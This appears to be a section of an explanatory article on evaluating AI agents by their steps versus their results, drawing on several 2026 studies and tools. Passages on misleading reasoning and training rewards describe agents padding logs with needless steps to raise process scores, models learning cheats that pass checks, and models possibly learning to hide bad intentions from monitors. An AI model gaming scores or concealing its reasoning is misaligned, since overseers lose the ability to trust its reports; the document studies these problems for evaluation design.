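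### What process scores add to results and cost

The main practical objection to process scores is that they may add little to what an evaluator already knows from a run's result and cost. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, using 1,255 runs in which agents wrote software tests to detect known bugs.

A developer can see immediately whether such a test fails on the faulty code, as it should, but can tell whether the test is good only after somebody fixes the bug. A good test passes once the bug is fixed, but still fails after an unrelated change that leaves the bug in place. The researchers hid the fixes from the agents, and from the judges in the main comparison. Of the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, only 208 were good.

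Yan and colleagues measured how often a prediction ranked a randomly chosen good test above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Predictions based on the visible result and the cost of the run did so 82.6% of the time, and adding a process score from a 32-billion-parameter model raised this to 87.6%. Process scores from four smaller models each added at most 2.3 percentage points, and none of these gains was clearly different from zero.

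Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, captured most of what the larger judge detected. Once the prediction included eight such counts, adding the judge improved it by only about two points, and by the stricter of two calculations the improvement could have been zero.

The researchers also told the larger judge how the agent's test had performed on the faulty code, and the judge's own accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.1%. The test result was useful evidence, so using it wasn't a mistake. But the judge's score no longer measured the steps separately from the result. An evaluator who adds that score to the result counts the same evidence twice, like the juror whose hunch about people who get sued already includes the accident.

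Process scores helped most where the visible result left the most doubt. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, 42.0% of those with above-median process scores were good, compared with 17.2% of the others.

These judges were much smaller than the leading models, and 91% of the good tests came from two software projects, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The study measured only how well process scores predict a later result. A refund issued without the required check breaks the company's rule even if the missed check doesn't help predict that result, so these findings don't count against reviewing an agent's steps to see whether it obeyed its instructions.

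### Rules that penalize valid routes

A process score can also penalize an agent for doing the job in an unexpected way. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the agent to use the support-desk tools in a fixed sequence. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and flagged none of the scripted correct runs. But when a model ran the desk itself, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the ordinary checker had passed. Some of the 27 may have contained real mistakes, since that checker didn't test whether the agent had read the policy. Even so, such a rule will fail an agent that gathers all the right information in a different sequence.

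Evaluators can instead specify what an agent must check and what it may not use, and let it choose its own steps. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this with a program that compares the log of a run with a set of limits. In one sample question, the agent must decide whether an employee named Morgan could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. The agent might find a report dated March 12 and answer yes. Even if that answer is correct, the agent based it on a report Morgan couldn't have read by March 5.

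A court can only ask jurors to ignore what they learned later, but GroundEval can detect when an agent has looked at later information, because documents have dates and the log records which ones the agent opened. When an agent reports finding no record of something, GroundEval can also check whether the agent searched the places where the record should be. In one of Flynt's examples, an agent gave a plausible answer without ever opening the document the answer depended on. Two leading models scored the answer at least 0.85, while GroundEval scored it zero.

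The program can enforce only the limits someone has given it. GroundEval drafts these limits from an observed run, and a person corrects them before use. An evaluator who writes the limits after a failure is again exposed to hindsight bias.

### Misleading reasons and unnecessary steps

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a process grader may rely on it. But Mohammadi and Flynt both point out that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. When Yan and colleagues hid the tools' output and left only the agent's own account, the larger judge's accuracy hardly changed (71.8%, compared with 72.8%). The agents' accounts may have been accurate, or the judge may have trusted them even when it had the evidence to check them.

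GroundEval avoids this problem by scoring only actions in the log, such as searches and opened documents. However, an agent can also take actions just to raise its score. If verification earns points, the agent can reread a file unnecessarily, much as directors protected by the business judgment rule can commission studies they don't need.

Training on process scores makes this more likely, because training reinforces whatever scores well. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't train its models against their written reasoning, since penalizing bad intentions there could teach a model to hide them. METR adds that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently.

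### How training rewards have changed

Early research on mathematics problems favored feedback on individual steps. As Mohammadi summarizes it, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on final answers alone produced a similar rate of wrong answers, but that models needed feedback on steps to get their reasoning right. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that feedback on steps was better for training models to check solutions. Both papers predate today's agents and concern problems whose answers are easy to check.

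Since then, many of the gains in AI reasoning have come from rewarding results that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. Both errors of outcome-based evaluation affect this training. Because a model makes many attempts, lucky successes and unlucky failures should largely average out. But a cheat that reliably passes the check earns the same reward as an honest solution, so the model learns to cheat.

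This kind of reward is also harder to use where nobody can check success quickly. In November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

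Developers can still use process scores to choose which examples a model learns from. Wu and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 5,000 successful runs, selected either at random or for their high process scores. Selecting by process score raised the average result score from 0.33 to 0.41 for the smallest model and from 0.55 to 0.64 for the largest. The models' process scores also rose, but that is weaker evidence of improvement because the researchers chose the examples using the same kind of score.

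### What evaluators can do that courts can't

A court sees one event, nearly always a harmful one, and can't have the same doctor treat the same patient again to see what usually happens. An evaluator can run an AI agent on the same task a hundred times and keep both the successes and the failures. The evaluator can also plant a mistake in one run and compare it with an otherwise identical correct run, or hide the outcome from the person or model scoring the steps.

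Evaluators also have better records than courts, which may have to reconstruct a decision from testimony and incomplete notes. An agent's log can show every document it opened and every change it made. But a complete log helps only if the evaluator or checking program reads the relevant part. In one of Im's runs, an automatic checker rejected a valid change to an order five times because it read only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came after that.

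Repeated runs are less useful for rare harms. If an agent causes a serious accident once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. An evaluator who looks for the careless step that makes the accident possible may need far fewer runs, because the agent may take that step often without causing harm.

Once an agent works for real customers, the company may lose some of these advantages. It can't repeat a real conversation exactly, and it usually has no answer key. If it investigates only complaints, it will see mostly failures, as a court does. A customer who received the correct refund has no reason to complain that the agent skipped the eligibility check. The company will find that breach only if it also examines runs that seem to have gone well.
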